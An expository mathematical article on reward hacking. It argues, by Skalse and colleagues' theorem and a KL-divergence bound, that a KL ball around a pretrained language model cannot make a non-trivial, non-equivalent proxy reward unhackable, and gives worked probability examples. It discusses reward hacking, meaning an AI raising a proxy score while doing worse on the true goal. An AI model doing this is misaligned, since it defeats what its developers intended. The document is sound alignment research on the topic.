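# Unhackable rewards within a KL ball around a pretrained policy

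## Proxy rewards, KL-regularised fine-tuning and the definition of unhackable

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward hacking happens when the reward in use (the proxy reward) is an imperfect stand-in for the reward that would express what the designers want (the true reward), and the system raises its score while doing worse at the real task. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles picking up bonus items and ignored the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this failure. Under this definition, a proxy is unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The paper also proves that, on large sets of possible behaviours, almost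 no proxy is unhackable.

Developers of language models routinely fine-tune a pretrained model against a proxy reward, and they usually penalise it for drifting from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. The question is whether this restriction shrinks the set of possible behaviours enough that the 2022 result no longer applies.

### Policies and visit counts

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, fixed probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. J(π) is the expected total reward from following π, where a reward that arrives t steps in counts for only γᵗ of its face value (γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1):

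J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The same number has a second form. Let the visit count F^π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. Each of those visits earns R(s, a), so adding up by state and action instead of by time step gives

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a), with the sum running over all states and actions.

J is therefore linear in the visit counts, with fixed weights given by the reward. If a policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two other policies, it earns the average of what those two earn, under both the true reward and every proxy. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strictness of unhackability to this linearity.

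J is usually not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent opens one door with probability p and, if it gets through, opens a second with probability q, earning 1 for getting through both. Without discounting, J = pq, which is not linear in p and q together. But J is linear in the visit count of "open the second door", which is also pq.

### A language model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that this makes a language model a policy even before any reinforcement learning, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

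One can also treat every token as a separate action. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did so, but their reward model scored only finished summaries and they set γ = 1, so treating the whole response as a single action leaves the expected reward unchanged. For one prompt there is then one state, the visit count of a response y is simply its probability p(y), and

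J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y), with the sum running over all responses y.

In this case J is linear in the probabilities themselves, which makes the examples below much easier to check. With many prompts, J is the average of such sums. If response length is capped, the number of possible responses is finite but very large. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, for one group of tasks, continuations of 24 tokens, which allows nearly 10^113 continuations of each prompt.

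The proxy r usually comes from human judgements. People compare several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose, though it makes mistakes. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards length. When people improved a summary with edits that also made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The human judgements can also fail to reflect the intended quality. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the labellers were not checking for the quality the researchers had in mind.

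### KL divergence, the KL penalty and the KL ball

Write π0 for the base policy, the pretrained or reference model from which fine-tuning starts. For one prompt, the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a policy π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ), with the sum again running over responses.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical, grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under π0, and is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π0 never produces. If π always gives one response that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under π0, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6, 8 or 10 nats in different experiments. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for π to always give a single response that π0 would produce about once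 in 22,000 tries.

The KL penalty enters training as a subtraction. Instead of the expected proxy reward alone, the training maximises

J_proxy(π) − β · KL(π‖π0),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to π0. In token-by-token implementations, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the penalty accrues at every token from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, while the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response.

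A KL ball is the set of all policies π with KL(π‖π0) at most some chosen radius. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formulates fine-tuning as maximising the expected proxy reward subject to an average divergence, over prompts, of at most K. If π* maximises the penalised objective for some β, and its divergence from π0 is K, then π* also has the highest proxy reward of any policy in the ball of radius K. Any policy in that ball with a higher proxy reward would have no larger a penalty than π*, so it would score higher on the penalised objective, which contradicts π* being the maximiser. Ziegler and colleagues used this connection in practice, adjusting β during training until the divergence settled near a target.

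The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a large open model, includes the KL penalty in the training objective but describes tuning its strength by domain. It reports that a weak penalty, or none at all, could work better for mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the KL penalty as the standard method and tests a replacement, which did better in the paper's own experiments.

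### Why staying close might help

Three reasons support keeping the fine-tuned policy close to the base policy. First, the reward model is trained on people's judgments of samples from the base policy or something near it, so it may score other kinds of text badly. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy within "the range where r is valid", and Stiennon and colleagues gave much the same reason. Second, the base policy carries information that the proxy leaves out. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the labelers judged only whether a continuation was, for instance, happy, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Third, an unrestrained optimiser can settle on a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this danger as the reason for treating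 the penalty as a trust region, a neighbourhood within which one is prepared to rely on the reward.

Experiments support this. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the outputs with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anticorrelated with human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true reward exactly. The true reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and then declined. Aouad and colleagues call a limit on divergence the "consensus recipe" of this line of research.

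In the same experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty let training reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. Any benefit from staying close to the initial policy therefore came from limiting how far the policy moved, and stopping training early would have worked as well as the penalty.

The curves do not establish that there is a radius, even a very small one, within which the proxy can be trusted completely. Each curve follows only the policies that a particular training method produced as it moved away from π0. The 2022 definitions also cover the many other policies at the same distance.

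### Hackable, trivial, equivalent

Fix an environment, a set of policies Π, and two rewards with expected totals J₁ and J₂. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable on Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two policies like this form an order reversal. If Π contains no order reversals, the two rewards are unhackable on Π. Both inequalities are strict, so policies that tie under either reward don't form a reversal. The definition is symmetric, so either reward can be the proxy.

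There are two simple kinds of unhackable pair. In the first, one of the rewards is trivial on Π, meaning that every policy in Π has the same expected reward. A trivial reward can never take part in a reversal, but it gives an optimiser no basis for choosing between policies. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent on Π, meaning that they put the policies of Π in the same order, ties included. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is just as good for choosing between policies, but finding one requires getting the whole ordering right, and people use proxies because nobody knows how to do that. A more useful result would be an unhackable pair in which neither reward is trivial and the two are not equivalent.

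The most natural candidate is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, a proxy that merges some distinctions which the true reward makes and changes nothing else. Formally, R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on Π if three conditions hold:

- whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′);
- whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), J₂(π) = J₂(π′);
- for at least one pair of policies, J₂ is equal and J₁ is not.

Each of these terms depends on Π, as a cleaning robot example from the same paper shows. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the robot's policy must be a fixed list of rooms, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A list with a higher proxy reward than another includes at least one more of the first two rooms, and leaving out the kitchen can at most cancel that gain in true reward. (A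 proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.) The first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the bedroom, with probability one half, earns an expected 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the bedroom policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

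Removing policies from a set can eliminate reversals but never create them, so it is sensible to try restricting the model to a KL ball.

In their definition, Skalse and colleagues also make no assumption about how an optimiser gets from one policy to another, on the grounds that deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are often erratic. Restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy reward rises would not change it, because any reversal is already a two-policy sequence of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the definition from rewards to models of the environment, describes safety in this sense as ordinal and global, meaning that it depends on the order of the policies across the whole set.

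This definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues themselves say. Some reversals involve behaviour that no training run would plausibly find. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward ranks solving climate change low, because a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change. Under the definition, a pair is hackable if hacking is possible, regardless of how likely it is or how much true reward would be lost.

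### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is correct and well explained, B is correct with a slightly worse explanation, and C is wrong. The true reward is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. The proxy reward depends only on correctness, so it is 1 for both A and B and 0 for C.

Suppose first that the model must always give A, always give B or always give C. These three policies form three pairs to check.

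| Policies | True reward | Proxy reward | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A, always B | 1 > 0.9 | 1 = 1 | no |
| always A, always C | 1 > 0 | 1 > 0 | no |
| always B, always C | 0.9 > 0 | 1 > 0 | no |

The pair is unhackable because no move that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. Neither reward is trivial, since both put C below the others, and the two are not equivalent, since only the proxy ties A with B. The proxy is a simplification of the true reward. A move from A to B lowers the true reward by 0.1 without changing the proxy, which is consistent with unhackability.

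A language model is not confined to three policies. It can give A, B and C with any probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C) that add up to 1, and then

J_true = p(A) + 0.9 · p(B) and J_proxy = p(A) + p(B).

The table covers only the three extreme cases of these formulas. Allowing mixtures produces reversals, including between policies very close to the base policy.

### The argument in two premises

What separates the two situations is whether the policy set contains an open subset, meaning a set of policies in which every member can move a little in every direction of policy space without leaving the set. Three isolated policies contain nothing of the kind. The argument that staying close to a pretrained model cannot make a proxy unhackable, except in the two uninteresting ways, has two premises:

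1. If a policy set contains an open subset, then any two rewards that are unhackable on that set are equivalent on it, or at least one of them is trivial on it.
2. A KL ball of any positive radius around a base policy with full support (one that gives every action a positive probability in every state) contains an open subset.

The first premise is the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues, and the second is a claim about KL divergence that needs a separate proof. If both are true, the only unhackable proxies for a non-trivial true reward inside the ball are those that rank every policy there as the true reward does and those that give every policy there the same expected return. The premises require only a radius greater than zero, so a tighter limit on divergence would not change the conclusion.

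## Why being unhackable on an open set of policies forces agreement everywhere

The first premise holds because expected reward J is linear in the visit counts, so a given change in visit counts changes J by the same amount wherever it starts. If some change raises J under one reward and lowers it under the other, a scaled-down copy of that change does the same, and a small enough copy fits inside any open set. The proof is shortest for a language model with a single prompt, where the visit counts are the probabilities of the responses.

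### One prompt

Suppose a prompt has n possible responses, and response y has true reward r(y) and proxy reward s(y). A policy gives each response a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A change in policy is therefore a list d of n numbers that add up to 0, where d(y) is the change in the probability of y. The expected true reward changes by Σ r(y) · d(y).

The entries of d add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every r(y) doesn't change this sum. Let a be the vector of true rewards with their mean subtracted, and let b be the same for the proxy rewards. Treating d as a vector too, we write |a| for the length of a and a·d for the sum of the products of matching entries. Then the change d moves J_true by a·d and J_proxy by b·d.

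If a is zero, every response has the same true reward and the true reward is trivial. The same goes for b and the proxy. If b is a positive multiple of a, the two expected rewards always rise and fall together, so they are equivalent. In every other case, consider the direction

d = a/|a| − b/|b|.

The entries of a add up to 0, and so do those of b, so the entries of d do as well and d is a possible change of policy. With θ for the angle between a and b,

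a·d = |a| · (1 − cos θ) > 0 and b·d = −|b| · (1 − cos θ) < 0.

Both inequalities are strict because cos θ equals 1 only when a and b point the same way. A step along d therefore raises the true reward and lowers the proxy, and a step along −d does the opposite. A short enough step from any member of an open set stays inside the set, so the set contains an order reversal.

In the earlier example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The angle between a and b is only about 5 degrees, and d is roughly (0.063, −0.066, 0.003). A step in nearly the opposite direction changes a policy's probabilities of A, B and C from 40%, 40% and 20% to 38%, 42.1% and 19.9%. The proxy reward rises from 0.8 to 0.801 because wrong answers become slightly rarer. The true reward falls from 0.76 to 0.7589 because the shift from A to B lowers it by more than the rarer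 wrong answers raise it.

The proof also shows that an unhackable, non-trivial proxy must equal a positive constant times the true reward, plus another constant, on every response. Ranking the responses correctly is not enough. A proxy of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C puts the three in the right order, but under it a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time scores higher than one that always gives B (0.6 against 0.5). Under the true reward, the policy that always gives B scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.6.

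With several prompts, the same calculation works if the rewards are centred separately for each prompt. The added constant can differ between prompts, but the multiplier has to be the same for all of them. If a proxy is twice the true reward on mathematics prompts and equal to it on all others, a policy can gain proxy reward by getting a little better at mathematics and somewhat worse at poetry, while its average true reward falls.

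### Why the general case is harder

The first premise is Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, which extends this to any finite decision process. The theorem holds wherever actions lead, provided every state is reachable, as the paper requires throughout.

The claim is false for functions in general. Joar Skalse's summary of his paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* compares ReLU and tanh, two functions common in neural networks. ReLU(x) is 0 for negative x and x otherwise, while tanh(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere. Moving from one number to another never raises one function while lowering the other, so they are "unhackable" on the whole number line. Yet neither is constant, and they are not equivalent, because ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value and tanh does not. A linear function cannot behave like ReLU, because one that is flat over any open region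 is flat everywhere.

An example from Skalse and colleagues shows how such a pair can rank policies differently by expected reward. An agent moves along a line. The true reward is a bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a coarser version of it. From position B, the agent can stay put or go to A or C with equal chances. Going has the higher expected true reward but the lower expected proxy reward. The proxy looks safe when we compare single positions, but it can misrank policies that randomise between them.

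In a longer process, as in the example of the two doors, J is usually not linear in the action probabilities, because mixing the action probabilities of two policies is different from mixing the policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway in which the agent can go left or right at each step. An agent that mixes the policies "always go left" and "always go right" tosses a coin once and keeps to the result, while an agent that averages their action probabilities tosses a coin at every step. If each end of the hallway is three steps away, the first agent always reaches an end in three steps, and the second does so a quarter of the time.

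### From policies to visit counts

Describing each policy by its visit counts avoids this problem, because J is linear in them. The argument then requires every open set of policies to map to an open set of visit counts, which Skalse and colleagues prove as Lemma 1.

Policies and visit counts have the same number of dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy is a table of |S|·|A| probabilities. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves |S|·(|A| − 1) free numbers. The |S|·|A| visit counts also satisfy one linear equation per state, because the total count for a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. This again leaves |S|·(|A| − 1) free numbers.

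No two policies in an open set share the same visit counts. Every policy in the set gives each action a positive probability, since a probability of zero would leave no room to move down. It therefore visits every state that any policy can reach. Let w(s) be its total count for state s. Then

F^π(s, a) = w(s) · π(a|s),

and dividing by w(s) recovers the policy. (This can fail outside an open set. If a policy never enters a certain room, its visit counts are the same whatever it would have done there.)

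The map from policies to visit counts is also continuous, because small changes in a policy make only small changes in its visit counts. The lemma then follows from invariance of domain, the topological theorem that a continuous one-to-one map from an open subset of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image.

### The three steps of the theorem

The proof shows that if the true and proxy rewards are non-trivial and unhackable on a policy set with an open subset, then any two policies π and π′ in the set with the same expected true reward also have the same expected proxy reward. This holds even if the two policies are far from the open subset.

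1. Choose a policy inside the open subset, with visit counts f₀, and let f and f′ be the visit counts of π and π′. Starting from f₀, go a small fraction δ of the way towards f, and call the end point g. Go the same fraction of the way from f₀ towards f′, and call that end point g′. By Lemma 1, if δ is small enough, g and g′ are the visit counts of two policies in the open subset.
2. The points with the same true reward as g form a flat surface, and so do the points with the same proxy reward as g. If the two surfaces were different they would cross at g, and one of the wedges between them would hold points with a higher true reward and a lower proxy reward than g. Some of those points would be close enough to g to belong to policies in the open subset, which would make the pair hackable. The surfaces must therefore coincide.
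3. The difference g − g′ is δ times f − f′. Since π and π′ tie under the true reward, g and g′ do too, so g′ lies on the surface through g. That is also the surface of equal proxy reward, so g and g′ tie under the proxy, and by linearity π and π′ do as well.

The same argument works with the two rewards exchanged, so they tie exactly the same policies. If the true reward ranks π strictly above π′, the proxy cannot tie them, and it cannot rank π′ strictly higher because the pair of rewards is unhackable. The proxy must therefore also rank π strictly above π′, so the two rewards rank the whole set identically.

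The wedge in the second step plays the same role as the direction d in the one-prompt case. This step also requires non-triviality, because a reward that is the same everywhere has no surface to compare.

### Policies that depend on the past

The policies considered so far depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues also give a much shorter argument, which needs no topology, for the set of all policies that can depend on the whole history.

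Suppose two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on this set. Then some policy π* maximizes expected reward under both. Otherwise, the best policy for the true reward and the best policy for the proxy would each strictly beat the other under its own reward, which is an order reversal. For the same reason, some policy π⊥ is worst under both.

Let π_λ be the policy that chooses π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise, then plays the chosen policy from start to finish. Its expected true reward and expected proxy reward both rise linearly with λ. Any policy π therefore matches the true reward of π_λ at exactly one value of λ, say α, and its proxy reward at exactly one value, say β. Suppose α were 0.3 and β were 0.5. Then π_0.4 would have more true reward than π but less proxy reward, which is another reversal. The same happens whenever α and β differ, so they must be equal for every policy.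 Both rewards then rank policies by the same number, so they are equivalent.

This argument fails for policies that depend only on the current state, because π_λ is usually not one of them. In the hallway, an agent that keeps to its first coin toss has to choose each move based on which way it has been going. This isn't a problem for language models that generate token by token, because their state is the whole text so far.

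To see this concretely, take one model that always answers "yes yes" and another that always answers "no no". Choosing one of them at random gives each answer half the time. A single language model can do the same by starting with either word with probability one half and then repeating it. For any two models, let P(x) be the probability that a response begins with the text x. The mixture's probability of adding token z after x is

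[ λ·P*(xz) + (1 − λ)·P⊥(xz) ] / [ λ·P*(x) + (1 − λ)·P⊥(x) ],

which depends only on the text so far. (If neither model ever produces x, any choice will do.)

The argument also works on smaller sets of response distributions, provided the set is closed and contains every mixture of its members. But two rewards that are equivalent on such a set may disagree outside it. In the three-response example, policies that give only A or C earn p(A) under both rewards, so the rewards are equivalent on this set. They disagree once the policies can also give B. This can't happen with an open set, because a policy in it can shift a little probability towards any response and stay in the set.

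### A proof by gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty, Esmeralda Whitammer, David Abel and colleagues (May 2026), proves the theorem in a different way. The paper is mainly about world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. A world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the real environment. The 2022 proof does not cover world models, because changing the environment changes the visit counts, so no single set of visit counts makes both expected rewards linear. The newer proof covers both world models and rewards.

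Its first lemma is that J is a rational function of the policy, meaning a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Let V be the list of expected future rewards from each state, R the list of expected immediate rewards and P the table of probabilities of going from one state to another, all under the policy π. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

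V = R + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of R and P are linear in the action probabilities, and Cramer's rule writes the solution as a ratio of determinants. If an agent in a single state continues with probability p, earning 1 each time, and otherwise stops for good, the formula gives J = p/(1 − γp).

Rational functions are less rigid than linear ones. But unlike ReLU, a linear or rational function that is constant on a small open region is constant throughout the connected region on which it is defined.

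The rest of the proof compares the gradients of the two expected rewards, which are the directions in which each rises fastest. Let u and v be the gradients of J_true and J_proxy at some policy in the open subset. If u and v point along different lines, some direction raises J_true and lowers J_proxy. If they point in opposite directions, u is such a direction. Short steps forwards and backwards along this direction give two policies that the rewards rank oppositely. If the steps are short enough, the curvature of J is too small to change this, and both policies are in the subset because it is open.

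In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way wherever both are non-zero in the open subset. The proof then shows in four stages that the two rewards are equivalent on all policies.

- The quantity |u|²·|v|² − (u·v)² is zero exactly when the gradients lie along the same line. It is a rational function of the policy and is zero throughout the open subset, so it is zero at every policy that gives all actions positive probability.
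- Neither gradient vanishes at any of these policies, because the rewards are non-trivial. The ratio of v to u therefore never passes through zero, and since it is positive in the open subset it stays positive.
- Any two of these policies with the same true reward are joined by a path along which the true reward does not change. The path runs at right angles to u, hence also to v, so the proxy reward doesn't change along it either. This makes the proxy reward a function of the true reward, and the positive ratio makes it an increasing function.
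- Policies that never take some action are limits of policies that take every action, and continuity extends the ranking to them.

The newer proof is not fully independent of the older one, because it uses Lemma 1 of Skalse and colleagues to show that the gradients don't vanish and that the paths exist. It replaces the geometric steps that follow the lemma and shows that this part of the argument doesn't need linearity. For two rewards in the same environment, though, linearity gives the more exact result that, for every policy, J_proxy equals the same positive constant times J_true plus another constant.

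### Agreement spreads beyond the open set

This last equation holds for all policies, not just those in the open subset. A proxy that is unhackable and non-trivial on a small neighbourhood of policies must therefore rank all policies as the true reward does, including policies that write gibberish or give only responses that policies in the neighbourhood rarely give.

Staying near ordinary text is meant to guard against a proxy that may be wrong about strange text, but it doesn't rule out hacking, because every policy in an open set gives strange responses a positive probability and the set has room to raise that probability slightly. Suppose a proxy agrees perfectly with the true reward on A, B and C, but scores a fourth response D at 0.5 when its true reward is 0. Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability to D, a quarter of it from A and the rest from C, raises the proxy reward by 0.00025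 and lowers the true reward by 0.00025. If D is very rare, the set may have room only for a much smaller version of this change. The loss then shrinks in proportion, but the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

The result also implies that someone who knew exactly how the true reward ranks the policies in one small open set would know how it ranks all policies. In practice this is little help, because the differences that reveal this ranking are far too small for human judges to detect.

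A designer might hope to reward a system for one limited job and leave out the wider values that the job does not seem to involve. Skalse and colleagues conclude that this narrow reward is hackable when it serves as a proxy for a reward that expresses those values. They take this as a reason to look at alternatives to reward optimisation, such as imitation learning, and to validate policies trained on learned rewards before deploying them, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

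### Nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The reversals would matter less if they involved only policies that no competent training method would produce. Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude such policies. One keeps only policies whose expected reward is within some ε > 0 of the best possible. The other keeps only policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, for some δ < 1.

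Both sets contain open subsets, so the theorem applies to both. For the first set, an optimal policy modified to act at random a tiny fraction of the time still has an expected reward less than ε below the best, and by continuity so do all sufficiently similar policies. For the second set, the proof starts from a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and replaces that action with a random one with some small probability. The printed proof requires this probability to be greater than δ, which must be a slip. With δ = 0.9, two actions and a replacement probability of 0.95, the favoured action would have a probability of only 0.525, which is below δ. A replacement probability below 1 − δ works, so the result still holds.

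The three responses again give simple examples. The change from A towards B that produced a reversal earlier also produces one under either restriction.

| Restriction | Probabilities of A, B, C before | Probabilities after | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward within 0.01 of the best | 50%, 49%, 1% | 48%, 51.1%, 0.9% | 0.990 → 0.991 | 0.941 → 0.9399 |
| One response has at least 95% | 97%, 2%, 1% | 96%, 3.05%, 0.95% | 0.990 → 0.9905 | 0.988 → 0.98745 |

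The theorem therefore still applies to policies that score well on the proxy or behave consistently. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* also lists policies sufficiently close to a given base policy among the sets the theorem covers, and this case includes the KL ball.

### Do the assumptions fit a language model?

Both papers assume finitely many states and actions. A language model meets this assumption if prompts and responses have a maximum length, which developers always set in practice. Without a maximum length, neither proof would apply as it stands.

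The reward must depend only on the current state and action. This restriction is mild because the state is the whole text so far, not just the last few words. A reward model's score for a complete response qualifies because it depends only on that text and the token that ends it. Noisy human ratings also qualify if their average for each text is fixed, because J depends only on that average.

The theorem does not cover the KL penalty, because the penalty for a given response changes with the probability the current policy gives it. The theorem therefore compares the true reward with the proxy reward before the trainer subtracts any penalty. It also does not cover a true reward that depends on the policy as a whole. For example, someone might want a model to give varied answers when many people ask the same question, and no score for individual answers can express that.

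The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable. Any sequence of tokens within the length limit can follow a prompt, so every partial response is reachable if its prompt ever occurs. If the software forbids certain continuations, one can delete them from the process and apply the theorem to what remains. One must also delete prompts that never occur, so "everywhere" covers only the prompts in use. An unhackable proxy must agree with the true reward about every policy on those prompts, but it could still be wrong about responses to others.

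*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also assumes a discount factor γ less than 1, and one step in the proof of Lemma 1 divides by 1 − γ. Language model training often uses γ = 1, as in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. A length limit removes this small mismatch because every response ends, so the visit counts are finite without discounting. The expected reward for a prompt is then a polynomial in the token probabilities.

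The general proof is not needed when responses have a length limit. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of each complete response, and dividing the probability of a longer text by that of the shorter text it extends recovers the token probability. When all the probabilities are positive, both conversions are continuous, so an open set of token-by-token policies corresponds to an open set of response distributions. The direction d then gives the reversal directly. The general theorem is still needed when a model exchanges messages with a user or calls outside tools, because the text then includes parts the model did not choose.

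The argument above treats the policy as a table in which every token probability can change separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than the table has entries, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open subset, and the theorem does not apply to them directly.

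## Why a KL ball around a full-support policy contains an open set

Skalse's remark that the theorem covers policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" doesn't specify how closeness is measured. Under Euclidean distance between action probabilities, the remark is true for every base policy. Even if the base policy never takes some action, there are policies arbitrarily close to it that take every action with positive probability, and each of those can be varied slightly in every direction within the set of policies. But KL is infinite for any policy that takes an action the base policy never takes. The second premise therefore requires the base policy to have full support, and the proof uses this condition.

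### The proof for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has n possible responses. Let p0(y) be the base policy's probability of response y, and let m be the smallest of these probabilities, which full support makes positive. For any other policy p, the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, applied to x = p(y)/p0(y), gives

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p · log(p/p0) ≤ Σ p · (p/p0 − 1) = Σ (p − p0)²/p0.

The last step works because p and p0 both add up to 1. Each denominator is at least m, so

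KL(p‖p0) ≤ |p − p0|²/m,

where |p − p0| is the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, derive this bound and some tighter ones. They also point out that no such bound holds in general without a condition on the base probabilities. Two distributions can be almost identical in their probabilities and still have an enormous KL divergence, if one of them gives a little weight to something that the other almost never produces.

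Now take a KL ball of radius ε. By the bound, p is inside the ball if |p − p0| is less than √(εm). The entries of p must also be positive, and they are if |p − p0| is less than m, because no single entry can then fall by as much as m. So every list of n numbers that adds up to 1 and lies closer to p0 than

min( m, √(εm) )

is a policy inside the ball. These lists form an open set, since each of them can move a little in any direction that keeps the total at 1. For a base policy of 50%, 30% and 20%, m is 0.2, and a ball of radius 0.01 nats contains everything within a distance of about 0.045.

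For a language model, the guaranteed distance is extremely small. With nearly 10^113 possible continuations, the least likely one has a probability of at most about 10^−113, and the guaranteed distance is no larger than that. The theorem works at any positive distance, so this doesn't weaken the conclusion, but it understates the size of the ball. If every response's probability changes by less than a fraction δ of itself, each term (p − p0)²/p0 is less than δ²·p0, and the terms add up to less than δ². A ball of radius 0.01 nats therefore contains every policy whose response probabilities are all within 10% of their base values, however many responses there are.

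KL varies continuously among full-support policies, so any full-support policy with a divergence strictly below ε has a small neighbourhood inside the ball. The open set therefore extends beyond the neighbourhood of p0, and an order reversal can start from any of these policies.

Full support is necessary as well as sufficient for the KL ball to contain an open set. Every policy in an open set gives every response a positive probability, but a policy with finite KL from the base policy gives zero probability to any response that the base policy cannot give.

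### Token-by-token policies and the reversed divergence

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The divergence between two distributions over responses is therefore also a sum:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ],

where sₜ is the text before token t and the average is over texts that π writes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a discounted version, in which the divergence at step t counts for γᵗ of its value.

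If responses have at most T tokens, keeping the divergence below ε/T at every token keeps the total below ε. For example, with 24 tokens and a limit of 6 nats, staying below 0.25 nats per token is enough. The proof for one prompt then applies to each next-token distribution separately. If m is the base policy's smallest next-token probability across all contexts, the ball contains every policy whose next-token distributions are all within a distance less than min(m, √(εm/T)) of the base policy's. These policies form an open set in the space of token-by-token policies.

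The same argument covers conversations and tool use, because the probabilities of a user's messages or a tool's outputs are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio π/π0. The argument also covers stricter rules that cap the divergence for each prompt or token instead of the average, because the open set above keeps the divergence at every token within its share of the limit.

Some methods use the reversed divergence, KL(p0‖p), which averages over the base policy's responses instead of the new policy's. The same inequality gives

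KL(p0‖p) ≤ Σ (p − p0)²/p,

with p in the denominator. If |p − p0| is less than m/2, every p(y) is at least m/2, and the sum is at most 2·|p − p0|²/m. Every policy closer to p0 than min(m/2, √(εm/2)) therefore lies inside the reversed ball of radius ε.

### A reversal inside the ball

Take the three responses again, with true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Let the base policy give them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and move to 48%, 32.1% and 19.9%. The divergence of the new policy is

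0.48 · log(0.48/0.5) + 0.321 · log(0.321/0.3) + 0.199 · log(0.199/0.2) ≈ 0.0011 nats.

The reversed divergence is also about 0.0011 nats. As in the earlier reversal, the proxy reward rises from 0.8 to 0.801 and the true reward falls from 0.77 to 0.7689.

The divergence here is thousands of times smaller than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for. A designer could set a limit below even this divergence, but a short enough step would stay within any positive limit.

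| Size of step | New probabilities of A, B, C | KL in nats | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 48%, 32.1%, 19.9% | 0.0011 | +0.001 | −0.0011 |
| one tenth | 49.8%, 30.21%, 19.99% | 0.000011 | +0.0001 | −0.00011 |
| one hundredth | 49.98%, 30.021%, 19.999% | 0.00000011 | +0.00001 | −0.000011 |

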